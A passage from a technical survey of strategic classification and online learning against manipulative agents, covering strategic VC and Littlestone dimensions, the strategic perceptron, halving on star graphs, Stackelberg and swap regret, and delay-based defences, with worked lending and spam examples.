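Gaming also creates a problem for Hardt's theory, which lets deployment change how common each set of features is but not which sets occur. Applicants who move up to a published cut-off break this condition by leaving an empty stretch below it. The average outcome at the cut-off then depends on who has bunched there, and it needn't be a fixed signal plus a multiple of the prediction. The theory fits recommendations and forecasts better than it fits a lender whose applicants know the rule.

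## Which guarantees of ordinary learning fail, and what replaces them

Results on retraining describe where a receiver will end up. Ordinary learning theory also bounds how much data a learner needs and how many mistakes it makes along the way, but most of these bounds can fail once agents respond to the classifier. Weaker bounds usually hold if the receiver knows how agents can change their features. How much weaker they are depends largely on whether the receiver sees the original features or only the altered ones.

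### Fitting a rule to a fixed sample

The PAC guarantee for a single cut-off extends to every class with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V, the largest number of observations that the class can label in every possible way. For rules that accept every score above a cut-off, V is 1, because no such rule can accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher. Whatever the distribution, a receiver needs at most a constant times (V + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples to get within ε of the lowest error in the class with probability 1 − δ.

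Sundaram and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for strategic agents if the strategic VC dimension replaces V. The strategic VC dimension is the largest number of agents for whom the class can produce every combination of decisions after the agents respond. It can be much larger than V.

A manipulation graph helps to show why. Each node is a possible set of features, and an arrow from x to x′ means that an agent with features x can present x′ instead. In the lender's graph, arrows run from each score to every score up to 0.2 above it. An agent moves only if the classifier rejects its own features and accepts a node it can reach. Let m be the largest number of arrows leaving any node.

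Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, construct an example that works for any m. With m = 4, applicant A can submit any one of the documents A1 to A4, and applicant B any one of B1 to B4. The class has four rules:

- rule 1 accepts nothing;
- rule 2 accepts only A2;
- rule 3 accepts only B3;
- rule 4 accepts only A4 and B4.

No pair of nodes gets all four combinations of decisions from these rules, so V is 1. For example, A4 and B4 always get the same decision, and no rule accepts both A2 and B3. But once the applicants have responded, rule 1 admits nobody, rule 2 admits only A, rule 3 admits only B, and rule 4 admits both. The strategic VC dimension is therefore 2. If each applicant has m documents, the construction produces every combination of decisions for log₂ m applicants, so 1,024 documents each are enough for ten applicants.

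Sundaram and colleagues show that the strategic VC dimension can be infinite even for straight-line rules in the plane, for which V is 3, if each agent has its own costs for moving in different directions. For n agents, the proof places 2ⁿ points on a circle, one for each possible set of accepted agents. Each agent can reach only the points whose sets include it, and anything between those points. A line that separates one point from the others then accepts exactly the agents in that point's set. No fixed sample size is therefore enough for every distribution of such agents.

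Limits on what agents can do restore learnability. Cohen and colleagues prove that the strategic VC dimension is at most of order V log(mV), so a finite m is enough for learning, with roughly log m times as much data. Sundaram and colleagues prove that linear rules on d features keep their ordinary dimension of d + 1 if every agent's cost of moving is the same norm of the change in features. With the separable costs of Hardt and colleagues, the strategic dimension is at most 2 for any class, as long as no agent is indifferent to the decision. A finite m isn't always necessary. The lender's applicants can reach infinitely many scores, but after they respond, each cut-off still acts as a cut-off 0.2 lower.

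Finding the best rule can also become harder. Without gaming, if some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, linear programming finds one quickly. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the strategic version of this task is NP-hard when agents differ arbitrarily in how much they want to be accepted, even if they all face the same costs. The task stays easy if every unqualified agent wants acceptance at least as much as any qualified one.

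These results assume that the training data contain the original features. A receiver who sees only altered features can accept everyone during training, so nobody has a reason to change their features. To collect 106 training examples this way, the lender would make about 53 loans to people who won't repay (own calculation).

### Misjudging what agents can do

In ordinary learning, small changes to the data usually cause small changes in error. In strategic classification, a small mistake about manipulation costs can cause a large increase in error. Suppose a lender wants to admit applicants with true scores of at least 0.5 and sets a cut-off of 0.7, believing they can add 0.2 to their scores, when they can add only 0.199 (own calculation). If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the lender wrongly rejects 0.1 per cent of applicants. But if 30 per cent have a true score of exactly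 0.5, the lender wrongly rejects all of them, because they can reach only 0.699. More data on true scores would not help, since it contains no information about manipulation costs. An unsure lender could lower the cut-off to 0.69. If the other 70 per cent of applicants are spread evenly, this would wrongly admit at most 0.7 per cent of all applicants, whether they can add 0.2 or 0.199.

The receiver can also try to learn the manipulation graph. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true graph is on a known, finite list, and that agents choose at random among the accepted nodes within reach. During training, the receiver sees each agent's features and then accepts every node except the agent's own. The agent moves to a random node within reach, which reveals one arrow of the graph.

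A graph with too many arrows is consistent with any such data. Suppose the lender's list has three candidates for the most that applicants can add, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the truth is 0.2. No observed move rules out 0.3, but a lender who believed it would set a cut-off of 0.8 and wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants (own calculation). The algorithm therefore picks, from the pairs of graph and rule that fit all the data, the pair whose graph has the fewest arrows at the observed nodes. It needs extra data of order m log(length of the list)/ε. If no pair fits all the data, the error may be up to m times that of the best pair.

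### The perceptron can cycle for ever

Lenders and spam filters often have to learn while making real decisions. Online learning theory gives upper bounds on the number of mistakes a learner makes on a sequence of agents, even if an opponent chooses the sequence.

The perceptron is a classic online algorithm that starts with w = 0 and accepts x if w·x ≥ 0. If it wrongly rejects x, it adds x to w, and if it wrongly accepts x, it subtracts x from w. Suppose no x is longer than R, and some w* gives w*·x ≥ 1 for every qualified agent and w*·x ≤ −1 for every unqualified one. The perceptron then makes at most R²|w*|² mistakes, however long the sequence.

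*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three agents where this fails. Agents A at (−1, 0) and C at (−0.5, −1) are unqualified, and B at (0, −1) is qualified. Each can move up to 0.5 in any direction.

| Arrival | w before | Features shown | Decision | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | Accept, wrong | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | Accept, right | (1, 0) |
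| C | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | Accept, wrong | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 1) | (0, −1) | Reject, wrong | (1, 0) |

If C and B keep taking turns, the last two rows repeat forever and every decision is wrong. C has moved to B's position, so the perceptron receives the same features with opposite labels. Without gaming, it would make at most 21 mistakes on these agents in any order (own calculation). Even with gaming, w = (1, 0.5) classifies every agent correctly, because only B is close enough to the boundary to cross it.

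Part of the repair is to raise the threshold. If the classifier requires agents to be at least 0.5 beyond the line w·x = 0, the agents who can be accepted are exactly those who start on or beyond that line. In the example, w = (1, 0) with this threshold classifies all three agents correctly (own calculation). The lender does the same when it raises its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7.

The updates must change too. An agent who appears exactly on the boundary may have started there or up to 0.5 behind it, so adding or subtracting the agent's observed features can move w the wrong way. Ahmadi and colleagues instead update with surrogate points, chosen so that every mistake still brings progress. When cost is proportional to straight-line distance and the learner knows how far agents can move, the number of mistakes isn't much larger than the ordinary bound. Another version learns the costs as it runs.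 The method also works when some agents can move farther than others, provided these distances differ by no more than half the margin between the two groups.

*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) shows that a related algorithm keeps its ordinary guarantees when features are uniformly distributed. With the raised threshold, it makes exactly the same predictions as the non-strategic version, and its updates behave similarly. Few real populations have uniformly distributed features, so the result is more useful for explaining why the raised threshold works than as a guarantee for lenders.

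### Halving on a star graph

Suppose a learner has N rules, one of which is perfect. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the rules that haven't yet made a mistake. Each time the majority is wrong, the algorithm eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which means at most nine for 1,000 rules.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) shows that the halving algorithm can keep making mistakes forever when agents respond to the classifier. One example is a star graph with a centre and four leaves. An agent at the centre can move to any leaf, but an agent at a leaf can move only to the centre. There are four rules, and rule i accepts only leaf i. The learner knows the graph but sees each agent only after it has moved, and then learns its true label.

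At first, each leaf has one vote out of four and the centre has none, so the majority rejects everything. A qualified agent at the centre has no reason to move and is wrongly rejected. Any of the four rules would have accepted this agent, because the agent would have moved to the leaf that rule accepts. The mistake eliminates no rule, so the learner repeats it with every such agent. Without gaming, the learner would make at most two mistakes.

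Letting the rules vote on final decisions instead doesn't solve the problem. All four rules would admit an agent who starts at the centre, but only one would admit an agent who starts at any given leaf, so the majority accepts the centre and rejects the leaves. An unqualified agent at leaf 3 can then get in by moving to the centre. The learner sees an unqualified agent at the centre but can't tell which leaf it came from, so it can't eliminate rule 3.

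Ahmadi, Blum and Yang solve this by lowering the threshold for acceptance. Their learner accepts a node if at least 1/(m + 2) of the remaining rules accept it, which is one sixth here. It therefore accepts every leaf and rejects the centre. Qualified agents at the centre move to a leaf and are accepted. An unqualified agent at leaf 3 is also accepted, but it has no reason to move, so the learner can eliminate rule 3. After at most three such mistakes, only the perfect rule is left.

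In general, this learner makes at most (m + 2) ln N mistakes, because every mistake eliminates at least 1/(m + 2) of the remaining rules:

- After a wrong acceptance, the learner eliminates every rule that accepts the node it saw, which is at least 1/(m + 2) of them. The perfect rule survives, since it must reject everything an unqualified agent can reach.
- After a wrong rejection, the learner knows that the agent hasn't moved and that every node within its reach was rejected. There are at most m + 1 such nodes, counting the agent's own, and less than 1/(m + 2) of the rules accept each one. More than 1/(m + 2) of the rules therefore reject all of them, and the learner eliminates these rules. The perfect rule accepts at least one of the nodes and survives.

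With 1,000 rules and ten possible moves, the limit is 82 mistakes instead of nine (own calculation).

Some dependence on m is unavoidable for a learner that doesn't randomize. On a star with m leaves, an opponent can force a mistake in every round. If the learner accepts the centre, the opponent sends an unqualified agent from a leaf. If it accepts only some leaves, the opponent sends an unqualified agent from one of them. If it rejects everything, the opponent sends a qualified agent from the centre. At most one rule would have erred in each round, so after the learner's first m − 1 mistakes, at least one rule would have made none. If the opponent continues forever, the learner is always wrong, while some fixed rule errs in at most 1/m of the rounds.

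Ahmadi, Blum and Yang show that a learner who overestimates what agents can do, by using a graph with extra arrows, still gets a guarantee of this kind, with the larger graph's m in the formula. Not knowing the graph at all is worse. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) contrasts the logarithmic guarantees of ordinary learning with the N mistakes that a learner may make by trying one rule after another until each fails. When the learner doesn't know what agents can do, it may be impossible to do substantially better than that.

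### Infinite classes and the Littlestone dimension

A mistake bound of log₂ N, where N is the number of rules in the class, is no use when the class is infinite. In ordinary online learning, the Littlestone dimension L replaces log₂ N. It is the number of mistakes an opponent can force by showing observations one at a time and always declaring the learner's answer wrong, as long as some rule in the class agrees with all the declared answers. The best deterministic learner makes at most L mistakes.

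Finite L is a much stronger requirement than finite V. For cut-offs on a continuous score, V is 1 but L is infinite, because the opponent can always ask about a point in the middle of the remaining range. If the lender's cut-off can take only 1,000 values, L is 9 (own calculation).

The strategic Littlestone dimension is the Littlestone dimension applied to final decisions, after agents have responded. Cohen and colleagues prove that it is at most of order L log m, and that some classes reach this bound. For a learner that knows the graph and sees each agent's original features before choosing a rule, this dimension gives the optimal number of mistakes.

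On the star, such a learner makes at most one mistake (own calculation). It accepts everything when an agent starts at the centre, since every rule would admit that agent, and rejects everything when an agent starts at a leaf. If a rejection is wrong, the learner knows the perfect rule is the one that accepts that leaf. A learner who must choose a rule before seeing the agent can make m − 1 mistakes on the same graph. The extra mistakes therefore come from not knowing where the agent starts when choosing the rule, not from gaming alone.

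Cohen and colleagues turn any ordinary online algorithm into a strategic one for learners who commit first. When the learner wrongly rejects an agent, the perfect rule must accept some node within that agent's reach. The learner doesn't know which, so it copies the algorithm once for each of these nodes, updates each copy as if its node should have been accepted, and divides the original's voting weight among the copies. A node needs only a small share of the total weight to be accepted, as in the biased vote on the star. The learner makes at most about L·m·log m mistakes, and every deterministic learner makes at least L(m − 1) on some sequence. Learning an agent's original features after the decision doesn't lower this minimum.

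### Two kinds of regret that conflict

When no rule is perfect, the usual aim is low regret. Ordinary online algorithms keep external regret low, which leads to stable mixtures but doesn't ensure low Stackelberg regret.

The self-fulfilling forecast from the section on retraining shows that the two can conflict. The receiver picks θ, the true value becomes p = 0.2 + 0.2θ, and the loss is ¼ − p² + (p − θ)². Let a and v be the average and variance of θ over many rounds. The regrets per round are then (own calculation):

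- external regret: (0.2 − 0.8a)² + 0.6v;
- Stackelberg regret: 0.6(a − ⅓)² + 0.6v.

External regret per round goes to zero only if θ settles at 0.25, and Stackelberg regret per round only if θ settles at 0.333. At θ = 0.25 the receiver's Stackelberg regret is about 0.0042 per round, and at θ = 0.333 its external regret is about 0.0044 per round, so no algorithm can bring both to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the same conflict can arise for linear classifiers with strategic agents.

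It can also arise for the lender. If one applicant in a hundred never games, the best cut-off is still 0.7, but a cut-off of 0.5 would have made no errors on the scores recorded under the 0.7 cut-off (own calculation). Stackelberg regret is the right measure for a receiver who cares about actual mistakes.

### Estimating a slope from losses alone

Stackelberg regret is hard to reduce because the learner never sees how an agent would have responded to another rule. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* solves this for a model of spam in which only spammers respond strategically to the classifier. Spammers maximize their score minus the cost of changing their message, whether or not the score crosses a threshold, so their messages change gradually as the classifier changes. The learner knows neither their original messages nor their costs.

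Suppose a message has one feature x, the classifier's weight is β, and changing x by u reduces the spammer's utility by au²/2. The spammer chooses u = β/a, which gives a score of βx + β²/a. The classifier's hinge loss on the message is max(0, 1 + βx + β²/a), which is convex in β (own calculation). If legitimate senders gamed in the same way, the loss on their messages would be max(0, 1 − βx − β²/a), which isn't convex, so convexity depends on the assumption that they don't.

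The same paper proves convexity for any number of features if the cost depends only on the change made, is convex, is positive for every nonzero change, and grows as the size of the change raised to a power greater than 1. With a power of exactly 1, a spammer would either change nothing or gain without limit by making ever larger changes.

The algorithm needs the slope of the loss to adjust the weights in the right direction. For legitimate messages it can calculate the slope directly. For spam it observes only the loss, so it deploys slightly altered weights, β + δS, where S is a random direction of length 1. With d features, the observed loss multiplied by (d/δ)S is, on average, the slope of a smoothed version of the loss. With one feature, S is 1 or −1, and the average is [loss(β + δ) − loss(β − δ)]/(2δ), the ordinary estimate of a slope from two points.

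A smaller δ makes this estimate less biased but noisier. When δ best balances bias and noise, the expected Stackelberg regret after T messages is of order √d · T^(3/4) if a fixed share of the messages are spam, the same slow rate as for a proactive receiver. If no messages are spam, the regret is of order √T.

The lender's applicants don't fit this model, because they either jump to the cut-off or stay where they are. Chen and colleagues have an algorithm for agents who jump, but *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* points out that the algorithm's regret bound depends on the data and can grow in proportion to T in bad cases.

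### Announcing a random draw

Randomizing helps against an opponent who chooses which agents arrive, but only if agents learn the result of the draw before they respond. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang show how it fails otherwise, using a star graph with ten leaves where agents move along edges for free. Agents know only the probability with which the learner accepts each node, and they move to the node with the highest probability that they can reach. If the centre's probability is at least one half, the opponent sends an unqualified agent from a leaf. If the centre's is lower but some leaf's is at least one half, the opponent sends an unqualified agent from that leaf. Otherwise, it sends a qualified agent from the centre. The learner errs at least half the time, while the best fixed rule errs in at most a tenth of the rounds.

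Now suppose the learner picks one of the ten rules at random and announces it. The opponent must choose the agent before the draw, but the agent responds after it. A qualified agent at the centre moves to the accepted leaf, and an unqualified agent at a leaf is accepted only one time in ten. Against this opponent, the learner errs at most a tenth of the time (own calculation). In ordinary online learning, by contrast, a learner gains nothing from revealing its random choices early.

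Braverman and Garg's example, in which hidden randomness raised accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent, doesn't contradict this. Their receiver knows the population, whereas an opponent who picks each agent can exploit whatever probabilities the learner chooses.

To learn quickly, the learner also needs to know how other rules would have performed. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang have it accept everyone in randomly chosen rounds, which reveals the agent's original features and lets the learner compute the loss of every rule. Their bound on Stackelberg regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, if the opponent adapts to the learner's past choices.

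*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* lowers this to √(T log N), which is the best possible rate even without gaming. The rate improves because rejected agents haven't moved, so every rejection also reveals original features. The learner therefore rarely needs to accept everyone. With a million agents (T) and 1,000 rules (N), it does so about once in 380 rounds, and the bound on mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule falls from about 67,000 to about 2,600, ignoring constant factors (own calculation).

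A lender might not be allowed to accept everyone, even occasionally. The same paper proves that a learner who may use only the N rules in its class can face extra regret of order N. This extra regret matters most when there are many rules and relatively few agents.

If one of the N rules is perfect, a simple method makes at most about √(T log N) mistakes in T rounds. In most rounds, the learner picks at random from the rules that haven't failed, and in the others it accepts everyone. Suppose a tenth of the remaining rules would misjudge the next agent. A random pick then errs with probability one tenth, and accepting everyone eliminates that tenth. The more likely a random pick is to err, the larger the share of rules the learner can eliminate by accepting everyone.

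This advantage doesn't last, because once T exceeds L·m², an opponent can make even a randomized learner err on the order of L·m times. For L = 1 and m = 100, randomizing therefore helps most in roughly the first 10,000 rounds. In the proof, the opponent hides the perfect rule and reveals little each time the learner guesses wrong. If the learner becomes too likely to accept everyone, the opponent sends an unqualified agent whose features reveal nothing about the rule.

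### What secrecy does to the bounds

The mistake bounds above assume that agents know the current rule. Shao and colleagues analyze the case where agents respond instead to an average of past rules, in which each round counts γ times as much as the one after it.

Agents keep responding to old rules after the learner has corrected itself. Suppose qualified agents can move left or right, and the learner has long accepted only the left but now correctly switches to accepting only the right. If γ is 0.9, agents keep moving left for seven rounds, and the learner wrongly rejects all of them. If γ is 0.99, this takes 69 rounds (own calculation). In general, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

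Misinformed agents may move and still be rejected, so the learner has to consider every node from which a rejected agent could have come. This uncertainty can multiply the number of mistakes by m′, the largest number of arrows entering any node.

Shao and colleagues' algorithm changes its rule only after several mistakes, to give agents time to catch up. For γ = 0.9, it waits for 12 mistakes (own calculation). A more cautious algorithm accepts anything that some remaining rule accepts, and makes a number of mistakes proportional to N, however long agents' memories are. Both guarantees require agents to respond exactly to the average. If agents keep making random errors, the learner may keep making mistakes forever, even though a perfect rule exists.

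The bounds below assume that a perfect rule exists and omit constant factors. Except in the first row, the learner also knows the manipulation graph.

| What the learner sees, and when | Mistakes it can guarantee | Mistakes an opponent can force |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered features, no gaming | L | L |
| Original features, before it picks a rule | L log m | L log m |
| Altered features, after it picks a rule | L·m·log m | L·m, if the learner is deterministic |
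| The same, but it announces a randomly drawn rule | The smaller of √(T·L·log m) and L·m·log m | The smaller of √(T·L) and L·m |
| Altered features, and agents respond to past rules | The smaller of L·m·m′·log(m·m′)/(1 − γ) and N | The smaller of L/(1 − γ) and N; L·m·m′ as γ approaches 0 |

All these bounds treat each agent as caring only about its own decision, which rules out senders who plan ahead.

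### Guarantees and their replacements

| Ordinary guarantee | Simplest failure | Replacement | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite VC dimension is enough to learn from a sample | Four rules that become more expressive once two applicants respond | A limit on the number of moves, or the same costs for everyone | Up to about log m times as much data |
| A small change in the data causes a small error | Many applicants who can only just reach the cut-off | A margin for doubt, or learning the graph from a known list | Some wrong acceptances, or more data |
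| The perceptron makes at most R²\|w*\|² mistakes | Two agents with opposite labels who show the same features | A raised threshold and surrogate points | Knowing or learning how far agents can move |
| Halving makes at most log₂ N mistakes | A qualified agent at the centre of a star | Accepting a node on 1/(m + 2) of the votes | About m times as many mistakes |
| Low external regret means few avoidable mistakes | A forecast that settles at 0.25 when 0.333 is better | Low Stackelberg regret | Deploying altered weights, or sometimes accepting everyone |
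| Hiding random choices does the learner no harm | Agents on a star who know only the probabilities | Announcing the draw before agents respond | Giving up secrecy |

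## Guarding against a sender who manipulates the learning process

The guarantees so far assume senders who consider only the current decision or commit permanently to one strategy. A sender who expects to deal with the same receiver for years can instead accept a worse outcome now to mislead the receiver as it learns.

Suppose a credit-repair firm advises every applicant of the lender with one cut-off, and only the firm knows how to add up to 0.2 to a score (own calculation). The firm wants as many clients as possible to get loans. The lender tries a cut-off of 0.5 for one round and 0.7 for the next, then keeps whichever had the lower error. If the firm helped everyone it could, the error would be 20 per cent at 0.5 and zero at 0.7, so the lender would keep 0.7. Instead, the firm doesn't help a handful of unqualified clients during the test of 0.5, which brings the error just under 20 per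 cent. During the test of 0.7 it helps nobody, so the lender wrongly rejects every qualified client between 0.5 and 0.7, who make up 20 per cent of applicants. The lender therefore keeps 0.5. A fifth of the firm's clients miss out on loans in one round, but an extra fifth get them in every later round.

### Building up a false record

Most of the theory on such senders concerns receivers that run a no-regret learner, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed decision in hindsight. Many of these learners are also mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose whatever has done best so far. Over T rounds, a mean-based learner picks an option with probability at most ε if that option's total past payoff is more than εT below that of the best option, where ε shrinks to zero as T grows. Standard algorithms such as multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and EXP3 are mean-based.

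Suppose a mail provider handles 1,000 mailings from one company (own calculation). Each mailing is either genuine or spam, and the provider finds out which only after deciding where to put it. The provider earns 3 for genuine mail in the inbox and loses 5 for spam there. In a side folder, it earns 1 for genuine mail and loses 1 for spam. Blocking a mailing earns it nothing. The company breaks even on genuine mail. Spam earns the company 3 in the inbox, 2 in the side folder and nothing if blocked.

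If the company commits to a fixed mixture and the provider best-responds, the company can earn at most 1,000. It gets that by sending two genuine mailings for every spam, which keeps it in the inbox, or equal numbers of each, which keeps it in the side folder. This is the company's Stackelberg payoff. Against a provider that follows the best past total, it can do better by sending all its genuine mail first:

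| Mailings | Content | Provider's choice | Company earns | Provider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Genuine | Inbox | 0 | 1,500 |
| 501–750 | Spam | Inbox | 750 | −1,250 |
| 751–1,000 | Spam | Side folder | 500 | −250 |

After 500 mailings, the inbox has a total of 1,500 and the side folder 500. Spam reduces the inbox's total faster, and both totals are 250 after mailing 750. The side folder then stays ahead of blocking until the end, although every mailing is now spam. The company earns 1,250.

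The provider ends with zero. Always choosing the side folder or always blocking would also have given zero, and always choosing the inbox would have given −1,000, so the provider has no regret in the usual sense. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) argues from a similar case that such learners are better described as "predictable" than as exploitable. But the provider would have done 250 better if it had blocked each time it instead chose the side folder, and ordinary regret does not count that loss.

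Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a sender can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against a no-regret learner if none of the learner's options is redundant. They also give a game with a larger gap than the one above. The sender's Stackelberg payoff in that game is zero, but it can earn about 1 per round against any mean-based learner by playing one action for the first half of the rounds and another for the second. The most it could earn in a single round is 2.

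### When the receiver only accepts or rejects

The trick works only if the provider has a third option. If the provider could only use the inbox or block, the company would earn 1,125 either way, whether it committed to the best mixture or sent all its genuine mail first (own calculation). Deng and colleagues prove that a sender can never beat its Stackelberg payoff on average against a no-regret learner when the learner has only two options. The same is true in a zero-sum game.

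This result helps against the seller from the section on boosting, who charged 15 in the low state whenever the buyers' running total allowed it. Those buyers lost 1.25 per period because they followed the total mechanically. A deterministic rule like theirs can't guarantee low regret, since an opponent can always prepare for its next choice.

Suppose the buyers instead run a randomized no-regret learner for that price (own calculation). They could get zero by always refusing, so they can't lose on average at 15. Each purchase loses them 5 in the low state and gains them 5 in the high state, so at least about half of their purchases must be in the high state. The seller earns 10 on a low-state sale but loses 5.4 on a high-state one, so one sale in each state earns it 4.6 in total. It would have earned 5 by charging 10 in the low state.

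### A buyer who overpays without regret

The receiver's private information gives the sender another way to manipulate the learning process. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer whose value for an item changes from round to round. The value is ¼ with probability ½, ½ with probability ¼, and 1 with probability ¼. Only the buyer sees the value, and the buyer runs a separate mean-based learner for each possible value. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of ¼ per round.

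The seller can do better by giving the item away for the first half of the game and charging 1 for the second half:

- With a value of 1, the buyer never loses by buying, so it always buys.
- With a value of ½, it gains ½ per purchase in the first half and loses ½ in the second, so buying stays ahead of not buying until the very end.
- With a value of ¼, it gains ¼ per purchase and then loses ¾, so it stops two thirds of the way through.

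The seller earns ⅓ per round. By adding more options to the menu and timing price changes carefully, the seller can earn arbitrarily close to ½, the item's average value, which leaves the buyer with almost nothing. The seller can choose the menu in advance, and the same menu works for any distribution of values.

The free offers work because they lead the buyer to bid above its value. A buyer that never considers such bids is safer but still exploitable. The seller can offer the item at ½ throughout and add an offer at ¼ after a third of the game. A buyer with a value of 1 keeps paying ½ to the end, because the cheaper offer's total payoff stays lower until the game ends. The seller then earns 7/24 per round on average.

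The learning behaviour in these examples is realistic, even though the examples may look contrived. Braverman and colleagues cite an earlier study that found most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with no-regret learning.

They also give the buyer a defence. In the giveaway example, a buyer with value ½ breaks even, but it would have gained ⅙ per round by copying its own behaviour at value ¼ and stopping earlier (own calculation). For each value, the improved algorithm learns to choose among all the bids and the option of acting as if the value were lower. The seller's total revenue then exceeds that of the best fixed price by at most order m√(δT), where m is the number of values and δ is the regret of the underlying learner. If δ grows like √T, the bound on the average excess per round shrinks like T^(−1/4) (own calculation).

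### Learning without swap regret

A learner's swap regret is how much more it could have earned by replacing every use of each option with another option, where the replacement can differ for each option. In the mail example, swap regret is 250, which the learner would have gained by blocking the mail it sent to the side folder. A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T.

If the receiver has low swap regret and no private information, the sender can't earn much more than its Stackelberg payoff. In the rounds where the receiver chose a particular option, low swap regret means that option was close to a best response to the sender's average behaviour in those rounds. The sender could have committed to that average and got the same response, so it can't have earned much more than its Stackelberg payoff in those rounds. The same holds for every other option. When the receiver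 has only two options, ordinary no-regret learning is enough, because the regret for reversing every choice equals the sum of the regrets for the two fixed choices.

A standard construction runs one ordinary learner for each option. The learner for the side folder, for example, learns what the provider should do whenever it is inclined to use the side folder. The provider then picks its probabilities so that applying all the learners' recommendations leaves those probabilities unchanged. With K options, the standard bound on average swap regret is √K times the bound on ordinary regret, so a receiver needs K times as many rounds to reach the same bound. The mail provider, with three options, needs three times as many (own calculation).

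*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states that any no-regret learner that a sender can't manipulate must also have no swap regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) warns that the sender's payoff can still take very long to fall to the Stackelberg level, and that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) studies players with limited funds, such as bidders in ad auctions. With these budgets, low swap regret is no longer achievable in general, but the paper gives a different learner that a sender still can't manipulate.

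A sender's total gain over T rounds may grow with T even when the average gain per round vanishes. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) asks whether a sender can reliably collect a surplus of order 1/η or ηT, whichever is larger, from a broad family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. The learning rate η sets how strongly the learner reacts to past payoffs. The larger term is minimized at η = 1/√T, where both terms equal √T. Over a million rounds, the surplus would then be of order 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per round (own calculation), which most receivers could tolerate. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) includes a version of matching pennies in which one kind of surplus can't exceed order √T.

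### Persuading a learning receiver

In the model of Cho and Libgober, a manipulative sender can change what its actions mean. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, give an example with two equally likely states, two signals and three decisions. Each cell shows the sender's payoff, then the receiver's:

| State | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
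| A | 0, just above 0 | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The paper prints −2 for the sender's payoff from Middle in state A, but its calculation needs 0.)

The sender wants the receiver to choose Right in state B. A receiver who knows what the signals mean chooses Right only if state A is at least as likely as B, so the sender's losses in A cancel out its gains in B. The sender's best payoff with a fixed signalling rule is therefore zero.

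Against a mean-based receiver, the sender can use signal 1 for A and signal 2 for B during the first half, then swap them. After the swap, the small total Left had built up for signal 1 soon disappears. Middle is now the correct action, but its total for signal 1 is still far below zero from the first half. The receiver therefore responds to signal 1 with Right for most of the second half, and the sender earns 2 each time. The receiver keeps responding to signal 2 with Middle, and the sender loses nothing. The sender averages about ½ per round.

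The receiver can guard against this manipulation by keeping its swap regret low for each signal separately. The sender then can't do better on average than with the best fixed signalling rule, even if it knows the state, the receiver's algorithm and the receiver's current probabilities. The receiver can do this by observing only the payoffs of its own decisions, without knowing how likely each state is.

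Lin and Chen also say how fast the advantage disappears. The sender's average gain over the best fixed rule is at most

2B(1 + 2/q)/M × (average swap regret).

B is the largest payoff the sender can have, q is the probability of the rarest state, and each decision beats all others by a margin of at least M under some belief. Suppose B is 1, M is ½ and there are three decisions, two signals and two equally likely states. After a million rounds, the sender can then gain at most about 0.085 per round, ignoring constant factors in the regret. If one state has a probability of only 1 per cent, the bound doesn't apply until about 2.9 million rounds (own calculation). More signals also slow the receiver down, so a sender can still delay it by spreading its behaviour over many actions.

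A receiver's occasional mistakes can hurt the sender more than they help it. If the receiver's average regret is 0.0001, the sender can gain at most on the order of 0.0001 but can lose on the order of 0.01. This is because a receiver with average regret δ may, with probability √δ, make a choice that is worse for itself by √δ, and each such choice may hurt the sender a lot.

### Waiting before acting on new data

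Low swap regret stops the sender from gaining more than its own Stackelberg payoff, but the receiver may still do poorly. A receiver that wants to lead has to make manipulation unprofitable while it learns. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) does this by delaying the receiver's reaction.

The method works against impatient senders. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth γ times as much to the sender as the same payoff now, perhaps because it will leave the market with probability 1 − γ. If the receiver ignores each observation for D rounds, manipulation can affect only payoffs from then on. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, these are worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) in total. A delay of

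D = H ln(H/ε), where H = 1/(1 − γ),

therefore ensures that the sender never gives up more than ε in the current round.

The credit-repair firm gives up one round's gain to win the same amount in every later round. The lender can make this manipulation unprofitable by waiting 21 rounds before acting on its two tests for γ = 0.9, or 458 rounds for γ = 0.99 (own calculation). The general formula gives a longer delay of 922 rounds for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

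Updating in batches doesn't guarantee a delay between receiving data and using it. If a provider retrains its spam filter on the first of each month on all the data it has received, spammers have an incentive to manipulate the data on the last day of the month. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by running two copies of the algorithm in alternate batches, so that each copy waits a full batch between receiving data and using it. This at most doubles the regret.

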